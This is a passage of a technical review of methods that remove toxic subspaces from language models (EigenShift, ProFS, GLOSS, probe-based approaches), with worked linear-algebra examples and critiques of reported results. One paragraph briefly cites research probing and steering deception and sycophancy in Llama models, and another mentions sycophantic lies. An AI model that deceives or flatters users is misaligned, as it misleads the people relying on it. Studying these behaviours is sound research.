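With α = 0 it becomes W(I − P), which is the same as projecting the selected directions out of the final hidden state. So the criticism of neurons leads Shaik and colleagues to remove a subspace, though only at the end of the network.

In LLaMA-2, EigenShift lowered the toxicity rate from 11.13% to 4.71% and raised perplexity from 6.23 to 9.84, a better result than AurA's on that model. On MPT-7B, EigenShift lowered toxicity to 2.33% with almost no rise in perplexity. On Falcon-7B, AurA removed slightly more toxicity, but EigenShift raised perplexity less. These comparisons use the raw scores because some of the percentage reductions printed for MPT and Falcon don't match them. EigenShift also worked in larger models. In a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA,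 toxicity fell from 11.20% to 5.50% and perplexity rose only from 4.49 to 4.70.

The LLaMA-2 result required deleting 1,024 of the 4,096 directions, a quarter of the space. Deleting the top 5 gave a toxicity rate of 9.42%, and deleting the top 410 gave 9.21%. Even the drop from 11.13% to about 9.4% seems more likely to come from a difference in sampling than from the edit. With five directions selected, the rate was between 9.2% and 9.4% for every α from −2 to 0.9, and multiplying five singular values by 0.9 left perplexity unchanged. Measured from 9.3%, the full edit roughly halves toxicity, rather than reducing it by the reported 58%.

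Toxicity could still occupy far fewer than a thousand dimensions. EigenShift takes its directions from the output matrix, which training shaped to predict all kinds of text, so a single toxic direction could have a small component along every one of them. In the same way, a diagonal line on a map runs partly north and partly east, and removing it by deleting whole map directions would require deleting both. The large number may therefore reflect a poor choice of axes. Removing a quarter of the output space may also reduce swearing partly by damaging the model, and a comparison with removing 1,024 randomly chosen directions would help to test this.

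Shaik and colleagues claim that EigenShift preserves the model's ability to recognise toxicity, because recognition and generation use separate subspaces. The edit doesn't change the layers before the output matrix, so any information there must survive. But their evidence is scores on algebra, logical fallacies and US foreign policy, which mostly changed by a point or two. Those scores suggest that general knowledge is intact, but they don't measure whether the model can still recognise toxicity.

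### From neurons to subspaces

The evidence against pinning toxicity on individual neurons is fairly strong. Two groups found that suppressing hundreds of toxic neurons had small effects across five models, and the neuron-level methods that do reduce toxicity change a large part of the network. I still expect some neurons to matter much more than others, especially in small models such as GPT-2 Medium.

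It is less clear what should replace neuron removal. Duan and colleagues argue that because removing neurons fails, a whole toxic subspace must be removed. The linear algebra supports part of this argument. In the two-dimensional example, projecting t out of the value vectors turns both a and b into (0, 1). Unlike removing any list of neurons, this blocks every combination that produces t, including those that depend on negative signs.

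However, this only helps if a small toxic subspace exists, and the failure of neuron removal doesn't show that one does. Deleting 500 neurons would have little effect if thousands of neurons across all layers wrote along one common direction, but also if each layer had its own toxic direction or different prompts relied on different ones. Deletion could also fail because attention carries much of the abuse over from the prompt, in which case editing the feed-forward weights would work poorly too, even with a well-chosen subspace. The neuron experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because each involves more components than anyone deleted.

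The best positive evidence for a direction comes from Yang and colleagues, who reduced toxicity in four different models by making small changes to half the neurons. They measured every neuron in every layer against one probe from the last layer, so they treated toxicity as a single direction throughout the network. But what a neuron in layer 5 writes along that probe can pass through the residual stream to the output and lower the probability of swearwords there, without any layer in between using the direction. The edit could therefore work even if the toxic subspace exists only near the output. Testing whether earlier layers have their own toxic subspace requires estimating it from their activations, as ProFS does.

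## How is a toxic subspace found in a single layer?

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) looked for a toxic subspace in the differences between paired sentences before ProFS did, in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*. They used BERT, which can turn a whole sentence into a single vector. To make each pair, they used a toxicity classifier to find the word that contributed most to a sentence's toxic score, masked it, and repeated this until the probability of toxicity fell below 0.25. In "You're a complete idiot if that's what you think", they masked only "idiot". They extracted 32 principal directions from the differences between the original and masked sentences, then kept seven of them.

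The subspace seemed to transfer well between datasets. One classifier flagged 867 of 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments. After Wang and colleagues projected out a subspace estimated from a different comment platform, the classifier flagged only one. When they instead projected out a subspace estimated from RealToxicityPrompts, it flagged 170.

However, they had trained this classifier on unedited embeddings and didn't retrain it. Projection can shift all the embeddings to one side of a classifier's threshold without making toxic and non-toxic sentences any harder to tell apart. Such a shift seems to have happened when they removed one candidate direction by itself. The number of flagged sentences roughly doubled, to 1,978 out of what appear to be 2,000, although the embeddings barely changed. Training a new classifier on the projected embeddings would have been a better test. The experiment also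 involved no text generation, so it provides little evidence about how a model comes to write abuse.

### ProFS step by step

Uppaal and colleagues apply the same idea to models that write text, and they edit the weights. They called the method DeTox in an earlier version of their paper, and some later papers still use that name.

From N pairs of sentences, ProFS builds a difference matrix in each layer it edits,

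T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻,

where each row of X⁺ is the vector for a toxic sentence and the same row of X⁻ is the vector for its non-toxic partner.

The second step protects ordinary language. The average of the non-toxic vectors, μ, projects onto commas, "the", "and" and other frequent tokens, so ProFS removes this direction from every row:

T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).

Uppaal and colleagues call this step centring, but centring T₀ would usually mean subtracting its average row. That would remove the average difference between toxic and non-toxic sentences, which is much of what the method is meant to find. Skipping the step altogether produced the gibberish described earlier.

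Finally, ProFS applies SVD to T and takes the first k directions as the toxic subspace. It then replaces W, the matrix of the layer's value vectors, with (I − P)W, where P is the projection onto that subspace. The whole procedure took 16 seconds for GPT-2 Medium on one graphics card.

Uppaal and colleagues had to choose the number of directions, k. They first used a statistical method for separating real factors from noise, capped at ten directions because they expected toxicity to lie in only the top few. It mostly suggested two or three per layer. They then used cross-validation and settled on two for GPT-2 Medium and ten for the larger models. The larger models' subspaces may therefore include a fair amount of material that isn't toxic.

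### When subtraction cancels the topic

The justification for subtracting pairs is a factor model, which treats each sentence vector as a sum of four parts:

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + u⁺
x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + u⁻

The first part is the common-word direction, in an amount a that can differ between the two sentences. The columns of B are the toxic directions, and f says how much of each the toxic sentence contains. The columns of C are context directions, such as politics or sport, with amounts g. The last part, u, is random noise. Subtracting gives

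x⁺ − x⁻ = (a⁺ − a⁻)μ + Bf + (u⁺ − u⁻).

If both sentences have the same g, the context term cancels in the difference. Projecting out μ removes the first term, so only toxicity and noise remain. If the sentences' topics differ, the difference also contains C(g⁺ − g⁻), which SVD can't distinguish from toxicity.

Uppaal and colleagues used pairs that Lee and colleagues had made for DPO, and these often don't match in this sense. Both halves of a pair begin with the same words from Wikipedia, but GPT-2 generated the rest of each half separately. In one printed example, the non-toxic half describes an advertisement with Donald Trump Jr. and the toxic half describes one with Snoop Dogg. In another, both halves are about netball associations and neither is abusive. Of the four "toxic" halves printed in the paper, two contain no abuse.

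Some context remains in the results. In layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium, the top tokens of the first direction are swearwords, and those of the second include "damn", "really", "kinda" and "stupid". The third direction gives "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement", and the fourth gives "nation", "globalization" and "empire". These last two directions would not appear if the factor model held exactly. Uppaal and colleagues identify them as context and exclude them from the GPT-2 edit by setting k to two.

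More data solves only part of this problem. If topics differ at random, a larger sample makes them less likely to skew the toxic directions, but topic remains a large source of variation and can still be one of the top k directions. If the halves differ systematically in something other than toxicity, more data doesn't help. The word "kinda" in the second direction suggests that this happens, because the toxic halves are more conversational than the encyclopedic ones. ProFS may be removing some informality along with the abuse.

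Uppaal and colleagues also give a bound on the error. If P* is the projection onto the true toxic directions (after removing μ), then

‖P − P*‖ ≤ constant × (size of the noise) / (size of the weakest toxic factor).

For a single toxic direction with independent random noise, the right-hand side shrinks roughly as 1/√N + 1/√D, where D is the number of dimensions. This helps explain why a few hundred pairs can be enough. However, the bound covers only the random noise u and assumes context has already cancelled.

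### Four pairs, one of them mismatched

Suppose activations have three dimensions, which stand for common words, toxicity and topic. Three of the pairs below match in topic and the fourth doesn't.

| Pair | Toxic | Non-toxic | Difference | Without common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 4, 1) | (5, 0, 1) | (1, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 2) | (4, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 2, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
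| 4 | (5, 3, 0) | (3, 0, −3) | (2, 3, 3) | (0, 3, 3) |

The average non-toxic vector is μ = (4, 0, 0), so removing it sets the first entry of each difference to zero. The first three pairs alone would give exactly the right direction, (0, 1, 0).

With all four pairs, the directions that SVD finds are the eigenvectors of TᵀT. For the toxicity and topic entries, this matrix has rows (33, 9) and (9, 9). Multiplying it by (3, 1) gives (108, 36), which is 36 times (3, 1), so the first direction is

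v₁ = (0, 3, 1)/√10 ≈ (0, 0.95, 0.32),

with a singular value of √36 = 6. The second is (0, 1, −3)/√10, with a singular value of √6, or about 2.4.

One mismatched pair in four tilts the toxic direction by about 18 degrees towards topic. Projecting out v₁ turns a purely toxic value vector (0, 1, 0) into (0, 0.1, −0.3), so a tenth of the toxicity remains. It also turns a purely topical vector (0, 0, 1) into (0, −0.3, 0.9), which points slightly away from toxicity. Setting k to two would remove all the toxicity, but it would also delete everything the layer writes about the topic.

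Suppose someone labels pair 1 the wrong way round, so that its row becomes (0, −4, 0). TᵀT adds up products of each row with itself, so the minus sign cancels and the directions stay the same. If a method averaged the differences instead, the error would move its direction from (0, 2.75, 0.75) to (0, 0.75, 0.75), which is halfway between toxicity and topic.

Uppaal and colleagues confirmed this robustness in GPT-2 Medium. When they swapped the labels in half of the 500 pairs, toxicity after ProFS rose only from 26.83% to 28.15%. Toxicity after DPO on the same pairs rose from 37.61% to 51.40%, above the unedited model's 48.00%. The small change for ProFS probably comes from μ, which the method computes from a mixture of toxic and non-toxic sentences once the labels are swapped.

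ProFS is robust to swapped labels because it ignores signs, but this also means it can't distinguish a difference that always points the same way, as toxicity should, from one that points either way at random, as topic often does. Averaging the differences would cancel the random one. The experiment also tests only swapped labels, so it doesn't show how many mismatched sentence pairs ProFS can tolerate, though the pairs it used were already far from clean.

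### Results in five models

The table gives the toxicity and perplexity that Uppaal and colleagues report, averaged over three random samples of pairs. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | After DPO | After ProFS | Perplexity, unedited | After ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.00% | 36.36% | 26.83% | 29.70 | 32.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45% | 36.42% | 30.40% | 7.49 | 7.99 |
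| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45% | 23.96% | 26.03% | 8.22 | 8.83 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47% | 45.31% | 43.49% | 14.67 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.31% | 43.67% | 37.36% | 13.24 | 14.53 |

ProFS leaves most of the toxicity in all five models. It removes 44% in GPT-2 Medium, 28% in Mistral, 22% in Mistral's fine-tuned version, 18% in GPT-J and 6% in OPT. The edit does little harm to reasoning and knowledge in the four larger models, where average accuracy on seven tests changes by less than a point.

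ProFS beats DPO in four of the five models, mainly because it needs less data. With 50 pairs, it reduced GPT-2's toxicity to 30.64%, while DPO hardly changed it. Lee and colleagues cut toxicity by more than half when they trained with DPO on about 6,000 pairs, so this comparison doesn't show that ProFS can remove more toxicity than DPO can. ProFS also did about as well as Toxification Reversal, an earlier method that reduced toxicity to 27.94% by steering GPT-2's attention heads as the model runs. Because that method acts on attention, its similar result is a reason not to assume that toxicity resides mainly in the feed-forward blocks.

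The result depends heavily on which layers are edited. In GPT-2 Medium, toxicity is 26.83% when layers 15 to 24 are edited, 32.04% for layers 10 to 20, and 44.81% for layers 5 to 15. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.63%, far above the unedited model, and perplexity to 38.41. Uppaal and colleagues plausibly attribute this to early layers processing shallower features. The results also mean that the top two directions of a difference matrix are not always toxic in any useful sense. SVD returns directions for every layer, and only the effect of removing them shows whether they carry toxicity.

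The paper does not compare ProFS with removing random directions, but the failure in the early layers serves as a rough control. It shows that deleting two directions from each of ten layers doesn't automatically make GPT-2 less toxic. Removing two random directions from each of layers 15 to 24 would be a cleaner comparison.

### The link to a DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS approximates what DPO would do in its first training step, with less noise. They use a simplified model in which the probability of the next token y is proportional to exp(w_yᵀWx), where x is the hidden state, W is a weight matrix and w_y is the token's output embedding. At the start of training, the DPO gradient for W is then, up to sign and a constant, the average over pairs of

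w⁺(x⁺)ᵀ − w⁻(x⁻)ᵀ,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the output embeddings of the toxic and non-toxic tokens.

If we substitute the factor model for x⁺ and x⁻, the gradient contains the toxic part Bf along with common words, noise and a context term, (w⁺ − w⁻)(Cg)ᵀ. The context term doesn't cancel here, even for perfectly matched pairs, because the two tokens have different embeddings. DPO has to average these unwanted parts away over many examples, whereas ProFS subtracts them or filters them out with SVD.

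The argument explains why ProFS needs less data, but the two edits aren't equivalent even in the simplified model. The toxic directions in this gradient are on the input side of W, so the matching edit would be W(I − P), which removes those directions from W's input. ProFS instead uses (I − P)W, which removes toxic directions from W's output.

The empirical evidence is also weaker than the phrase "denoised DPO" suggests. Uppaal and colleagues computed real first-step gradients G for GPT-2's value vectors and measured ‖PG‖/‖G‖, the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in the toxic subspace. For two random directions this would be about 0.04. The measured values are several times higher in the later layers and increase with the number of pairs, as expected from the theory. But even at the highest value, about 0.45, roughly four fifths of the gradient's squared length is outside the subspace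 (1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.8). Some of this is surely noise, but some may be toxicity that ProFS misses.

### From 500 pairs to every other prompt

The factor model uses the same matrix B, and therefore the same directions, for every sentence, and only the amounts f vary. ProFS therefore assumes that a subspace estimated from a few hundred pairs also applies to every other prompt. If some prompts lead to abuse along a direction that never appears in the pairs, SVD can't find that direction, however many similar pairs a researcher adds.

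Part of the evidence for this assumption is that the estimate is stable. Uppaal and colleagues compared the subspaces from different samples of pairs and found very high agreement, even between a sample of 50 and one of 500. This shows that 50 pairs represent the collection well, but because all the samples came from that collection, it doesn't show whether the collection represents other text.

The RealToxicityPrompts scores are better evidence because the test prompts come from web pages linked on Reddit, while the pairs are GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The edit still removed 44% of GPT-2's toxicity on these prompts, so at least part of the toxic subspace is shared across the two sources.

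It is harder to tell how widely the subspace is shared across prompts. GPT-2's toxicity was almost the same with 500 pairs (26.83%) as with 1,000 (26.62%), so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain the remaining toxicity. Some prompts may rely on directions that the pairs lack, but toxicity could also survive along directions below the top two, or reach the output through attention. An average over 1,199 prompts can't separate these explanations. It would help to know whether the edit lowers toxicity a little on most prompts, or almost completely on some and not at all on others.

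All the datasets in the paper are in English. Uppaal and colleagues also tested prompts with harmful intent but no toxic vocabulary, such as a request for help with a phishing website, and say that the edited Mistral recognised the intent. They estimated a new subspace for this test from a dataset of helpful and harmless responses, so the result doesn't show that the toxicity subspace covers such prompts. They also give only a couple of examples as evidence, and in one of them the edited model's reply is that the user can't do it but will "probably succeed".

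*A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) warns that removing a toxic subspace may also remove neutral information, and argues that ProFS depends on how closely new text resembles the examples. Both concerns are reasonable given the mismatched pairs, but the paper's comparison of its own rewriting method with a looser version of ProFS doesn't measure either effect.

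ProFS assumes a fixed subspace only within a layer. It computes a separate P for each layer it edits, without requiring them to match. In GPT-2, the first direction in both layers 14 and 16 favours swearwords, and the second favours "damn" and "stupid". Uppaal and colleagues take this as a sign that toxicity is encoded similarly across layers, but two vectors can favour the same tokens and still point in quite different directions. Duan and colleagues also argue that estimating subspaces one layer at a time has critical limitations.

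## Do all layers share the same toxic subspace?

Duan and colleagues attribute these limitations to some layers expressing toxicity more strongly than others. They multiply the toxic term in ProFS's factor model by a number that varies from layer to layer. Where this number is small, a toxic sentence and its partner differ mostly by noise, so SVD returns noise. As evidence, they projected each layer's first SVD direction in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B into the vocabulary. Several middle layers gave mostly swearwords, while GPT-2's last layer gave "and", "the" and "a", and Qwen3's gave "Conference" and "Broadcasting".

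Their solution is to pool the layers. If every layer uses the same toxic directions, researchers can find them in the layers where they are clear and use them in the layers where they aren't. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) claimed that all layers share the toxic subspace. The revised paper, published in the ACL proceedings in July 2026, makes a similar case with newer models.

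Some of the apparent noise may come from reversed directions. SVD determines each direction only up to its sign, so a toxic direction can come out reversed, with the tokens least associated with abuse at the top. In Qwen3, the top tokens of layers 7 and 21 include swearwords, but those of layer 12 include "ratified" and the beginnings of "municipal" and "international". These are roughly the tokens one would expect from reversing a direction that separates abusive, conversational text from formal text, so layer 12 may not be especially noisy.

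### From many candidates to one projection

GLOSS starts like ProFS, by extracting the top k directions in each layer. It then puts the candidates from all layers into one list and scores each candidate v:

score(v) = (number of v's top m tokens on a bad-word list) / m.

The list comes from Gehman and colleagues and is bound to favour swearing over politely worded abuse. GLOSS keeps every candidate whose score exceeds

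τ = mean score + s × standard deviation,

where s was apparently 1 or 2, depending on the model. Suppose eight candidates score 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is about 0.3, so with s = 1 the threshold is about 0.5 and only the last two survive.

GLOSS then condenses the remaining vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. It keeps the fewest components that account for 75% or 80% of that variation. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the first component points midway between them and accounts for (1 + c)/2 of the variation. If c is 0.8, that is 90%, so GLOSS keeps only this component, and projecting it out leaves 10% of each vector's squared length. If c is 0.4, the first component accounts for only 70%, so GLOSS keeps both dimensions.

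This calculation assumes that GLOSS skips the usual first step of PCA, which is to subtract the average of the vectors. That step would remove what the toxic directions have in common. The paper doesn't specify whether GLOSS does this, but most of the components it lists still promote swearwords, which suggests that the common part was not removed.

Finally, GLOSS projects these components out of the feed-forward weights in a range of layers, using the same projection in each.

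The resulting subspaces have between 5 and 14 dimensions, less than half a percent of the space in each of the six models tested. Duan and colleagues present this as a sign that toxicity has a compact structure. It is also evidence of sharing if each subspace summarises many more directions than it has dimensions, but the paper doesn't report how many directions went into each one. At most a fifth of any set of scores can lie two standard deviations above the mean, so with ten candidates per layer, for example, the seven-dimensional subspace of Llama-3.1-8B could summarise anything from 7 to 64 directions. Seven dimensions would be evidence of sharing if there were 64 directions, but not if there were only 7.

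The paper also lists the top tokens for two directions from each subspace, mostly swearwords and sexual terms. But its lists for Llama-3.1 and Gemma2 are identical to the 2025 preprint's lists for OPT and Mistral. Models with different vocabularies are unlikely to produce identical lists, so some of these are probably mistakes. I wouldn't count them as evidence that the pattern holds across models.

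### GLOSS against ProFS

The table gives the main results on RealToxicityPrompts. Both methods used 500 pairs.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | ProFS | GLOSS | Perplexity, unedited | ProFS | GLOSS | Layers edited, ProFS | Layers edited, GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 12.47 | 11.38 | 10–28 | 6–28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 10.75 | 10.14 | 25–48 | 16–48 |
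| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 11.59 | 11.16 | 15–32 | 15–32 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 18.76 | 17.37 | 20–42 | 20–42 |

GLOSS has lower toxicity and perplexity than ProFS on all four models, but the gain varies a lot. Toxicity falls from 0.317 to 0.253 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.231 to 0.228 on Gemma2. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average near 0.25 over 1,199 prompts can be as high as 0.0125. The toxicity gains on Gemma2 and Qwen3-14B could therefore easily be due to chance, while those on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1 are too large to be chance. The preprint, which covers older models, reports gains between 0.033 for Mistral and 0.091 for GPT-J.

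The comparison is imperfect because GLOSS edits more layers than ProFS in the Qwen3 models. The layer ranges for Qwen3-14B also seem to contain an error, since that model has only 40 layers. The best evidence for GLOSS therefore comes from Llama-3.1, where both methods edit layers 15 to 32 and GLOSS lowers toxicity by 0.051 more than ProFS.

Duan and colleagues repeated the test with about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a dataset with longer contexts. GLOSS again beat ProFS on all four models, with toxicity of 0.134 against 0.388 on Qwen3-8B and margins of 0.022 to 0.053 on the others. It also beat DPO with 2,000 pairs on both sets of prompts. A method that doesn't edit the model did about as well on RealToxicityPrompts, with toxicity between 0.242 and 0.276. The model is prompted to check its own output, try again up to three times and then refuse.

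GLOSS is probably a better edit than ProFS, but this is not clear evidence for a shared subspace. Unlike ProFS, GLOSS both pools the layers and uses a bad-word list to choose among directions, so its advantage may not come from using the same subspace in every layer.

### Ranking matters more than pooling

Two ablations in the 2026 paper help separate these. One removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, perpendicular to the toxic one. The other pools the candidates from all layers without ranking them. The table shows toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts.

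| Model | Unedited | Random subspace | ProFS | GLOSS without ranking | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.473 | 0.277 | 0.283 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.462 | 0.317 | 0.298 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.473 | 0.227 | 0.248 | 0.214 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.458 | 0.374 | 0.304 | 0.283 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.413 | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.245 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 | 0.414 | 0.231 | 0.267 | 0.228 |

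Removing a random subspace changes toxicity by at most 0.014, so GLOSS removes something specific to toxicity. The ProFS paper lacked this control. General damage doesn't explain the effect of GLOSS either, because the random edit did more damage, raising perplexity in Qwen3-8B from 10.60 to 13.83. The GLOSS paper doesn't explain this increase, which is surprisingly large because a random eight-dimensional subspace should contain only about 0.2% of a value vector's squared length.

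But the random control tells us nothing about sharing. A set of separate subspaces, one for each layer, would pass it too.

The ablation without ranking is more informative, and it suggests that the word list, rather than pooling, accounts for most of GLOSS's advantage. Without ranking, GLOSS does worse than ProFS on four of the six models. It does better on Qwen3-8B, but perplexity there rises to 15.24, compared with 12.47 for ProFS.

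Duan and colleagues could reply that pooling only makes sense after removing the candidates from noisy layers. That is fair, but then the crucial comparison is missing. It would rank the candidates with the same word list, then remove from each layer only the directions that came from that layer. If this worked as well as GLOSS, the shared projection would add nothing. If GLOSS still did better, some layers would be benefiting from directions found in other layers.

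Ranking also creates some of the similarity that GLOSS is meant to find. A layer may represent abuse in a form that later layers must process before it can affect word choice. That layer's direction will have unremarkable top tokens, so GLOSS discards the direction before building the subspace. The remaining directions all promote words on the same list, so it isn't surprising that they resemble each other more than the full set did.

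The effect of sample size also fits poorly with the argument for pooling layers, which was that small samples make the subspaces of individual layers too noisy. If pooling solved this problem, GLOSS should do relatively well with few pairs. But with 50 pairs, it lowered toxicity in Qwen3-8B only from 0.452 to 0.428, and it also achieved little in the other five models. Toxicity in Qwen3-8B fell to 0.384 with 100 pairs, 0.326 with 200 and 0.253 with 500, while another 1,500 pairs brought it only to 0.250. ProFS achieved most of its effect on GPT-2 Medium with 50 pairs. The models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but running both methods on one model with 50 pairs would be an easy way to make one.

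### Why the transfer experiment fails

The most direct argument for a global subspace is an experiment by Duan and colleagues that applied a toxic direction from one layer to others. They ran 1,000 non-toxic Wikipedia sentences through GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B and averaged the activations in each layer. They then took a toxic direction from a middle layer (layer 14 in GPT-2 and layer 20 in Qwen3), added 100 times that direction to the averages from the first and last layers, and projected the results into the vocabulary. In both layers of both models, the top tokens changed from harmless ones to mostly swearwords. Duan and colleagues call this strong evidence that toxic directions are shared throughout the model.

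However, the projection is linear, so

E(x + αd) = Ex + αEd.

Only the first term depends on the layer. When α is large enough, the second term determines the ranking, so the top tokens are those of d.

Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "court" and one swearword. Let the scores Ex be (2, 6, −4) in the first layer and (9, 1, −3) in the last, and let Ed be (0, −0.1, 0.3).

| α | First layer | Last layer |
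|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 6, −4) | (9, 1, −3) |
| 1 | (2, 5.9, −3.7) | (9, 0.9, −2.7) |
| 100 | (2, −4, 26) | (9, −9, 27) |

With α = 100, the swearword ranks first in both layers, but it would also rank first if x were a random vector, so the example doesn't show what either layer does with toxicity. The same procedure with a direction that promotes the names of cheeses would put cheeses at the top in every layer. Getting the same result in every layer therefore doesn't show that the model has a global toxic subspace.

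The experiment also skips the rest of the model. It adds two vectors and multiplies the sum by the output matrix, so we can't learn from it how layer 2 would respond to a shifted activation from layer 1. It shows only that d promotes swearwords, which Duan and colleagues already knew from projecting d by itself.

A smaller push would be an improvement. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, study deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scale each direction so that one unit moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average with it. They then run the model with pushes of up to two units in either direction and measure what changes. Doing the same for toxicity would keep the push within the range that real text produces. But it wouldn't settle whether layers share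 a direction, since a push in an early layer can reach the output even if no layer in between uses it.

### What would show sharing

A better test would measure what each layer writes. For each layer m, let Δₘ be the average difference between its feed-forward outputs on toxic and non-toxic sentences, using sentences that played no part in finding the subspaces. Let Pₗ be the projection onto a toxic subspace from another layer l. The share of layer m's toxic difference that lies in layer l's subspace is

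‖PₗΔₘ‖² / ‖Δₘ‖².

A random eight-dimensional subspace in 4,096 dimensions would give a share of about 0.2%. If all layers write toxicity into the same subspace, the share should be far above 0.2% for every pair of layers, and close to the share for layer m's own subspace. If only neighbouring layers share a subspace, it will be high for pairs such as layers 20 and 21 and fall towards 0.2% for distant pairs such as layers 5 and 20.

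Yang and colleagues measured every neuron's contribution along a toxicity probe before and after DPO. Researchers could adapt this method to compare toxic with non-toxic text, then add up the contributions in each layer to see how much each layer writes along that one direction.

One could then test the effect on output by changing how GLOSS assigns its projections. One version would give each edited layer a subspace built only from distant layers, such as those at least five layers away. This excludes nearby layers, whose directions can be nearly identical even in a model with no global subspace. A second version would give each layer a subspace of the same size built from its own directions, filtered with the same word list. If both lowered toxicity equally at the same perplexity, that would be strong evidence that the layers share some toxic directions.

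### The evidence from probes

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* reaches the opposite conclusion from GLOSS. It trains logistic-regression probes on the last token's hidden state in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using human-annotated text from the TRuST dataset. Probes from adjacent layers are moderately similar, while most other pairs have cosine similarities below 0.5, though similarity is higher in the late layers. The paper infers that the representation of toxicity rotates across layers.

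The paper uses these probes to fine-tune models, pushing the hidden states of toxic text in each of nine layers towards being perpendicular to that layer's probe direction. Toxicity fell by 6% to 24% across four models, compared with 2% to 3% for an objective designed to make models forget dangerous knowledge. This shows that the probe directions are useful, but not that they need to differ between layers, because the experiments vary which layers are trained and never use one common direction in all nine.

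The cosines are also weaker evidence against sharing than they look. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.4 is 25 times as large, so two layers with that similarity have a good deal in common, even though deleting one layer's direction would still miss most of the other's.

Another problem is that probes are noisy. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained ten toxicity probes on the same layer of Gemma-3-1B, each with a different set of 500 samples. Only the training samples differed, yet the average cosine similarity between probes was just 0.25, with values from about 0.17 to 0.33. They point out that in a space with so many dimensions, many weakly correlated directions can classify about equally well.

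If the Llama-3.1 probes were this noisy, we would expect a cosine of about 0.25 between two layers even if their underlying directions were identical. They may well be less noisy, since the training sets and models differ, and probes trained on the same examples in two layers will share some of their errors. One could measure the noise by splitting the training data in half, training a probe on each half in every layer, and computing the cosine between the two probes in each layer. If these within-layer cosines are r₁ and r₂ for two layers and the errors are independent, the cosine between the layers' underlying directions is roughly the observed cosine divided by √(r₁r₂). For example, if r₁ and r₂ were both 0.5, an observed cosine of 0.4 would imply an underlying cosine of roughly 0.8.

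### Same difference, different probes

Even with unlimited data, two layers could represent toxicity along the same direction and have quite different probes. A probe's weights depend on the difference between the toxic and non-toxic averages, but also on how activations vary for other reasons, such as topic and length. If both classes have covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

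where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages. The probe puts less weight on directions that vary a lot, because they are less reliable guides to toxicity.

Take two layers with two-dimensional activations. In both, the toxic average differs from the non-toxic average by (1, 1), so toxicity shifts the activations in exactly the same direction. In layer A, the variances of the two coordinates are 1 and 4. In layer B, they are 4 and 1. There is no correlation between the coordinates. The probes are then

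w_A = (1/1, 1/4) = (1, 0.25) and w_B = (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1).

The two probes have a dot product of 0.5 and each has a squared length of 1.0625, so their cosine is 0.5/1.0625 ≈ 0.47, which is an angle of more than 60 degrees. The toxicity direction is the same in both layers, and the probes differ because the variation they have to avoid changes. Someone who saw only the probes would wrongly conclude that toxicity rotates between the layers.

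Two probes can also have a high cosine even when toxicity shifts their layers in different ways. The probes for Llama-3.1 used L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and pulls the probe towards the difference between averages. This reduces the problem, but how much depends on the strength of the penalty. Comparing the differences between averages as well as the probes would be more informative.

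Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, show how much covariance can matter in practice. They trained probes on different kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested each probe on the other kinds. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data,

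wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b),

explained 98%. This quantity is the correlation between the scores that the two probes assign to the same activations, which is closer to what we usually want to know. Their data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so an ordinary cosine gave weight to thousands of dimensions that hardly affected any score.

They also found that poor transfer between probes doesn't rule out a common direction. Probes trained on facts mostly failed on sycophantic lies, but a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. The equivalent test for layers would be to train one toxicity probe on activations from all layers together. If it worked, that would show that one direction can detect toxicity at every depth, though the model might still not use that direction. When Ying and colleagues steered along their general truth direction,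 the model got slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along the more specific directions helped.

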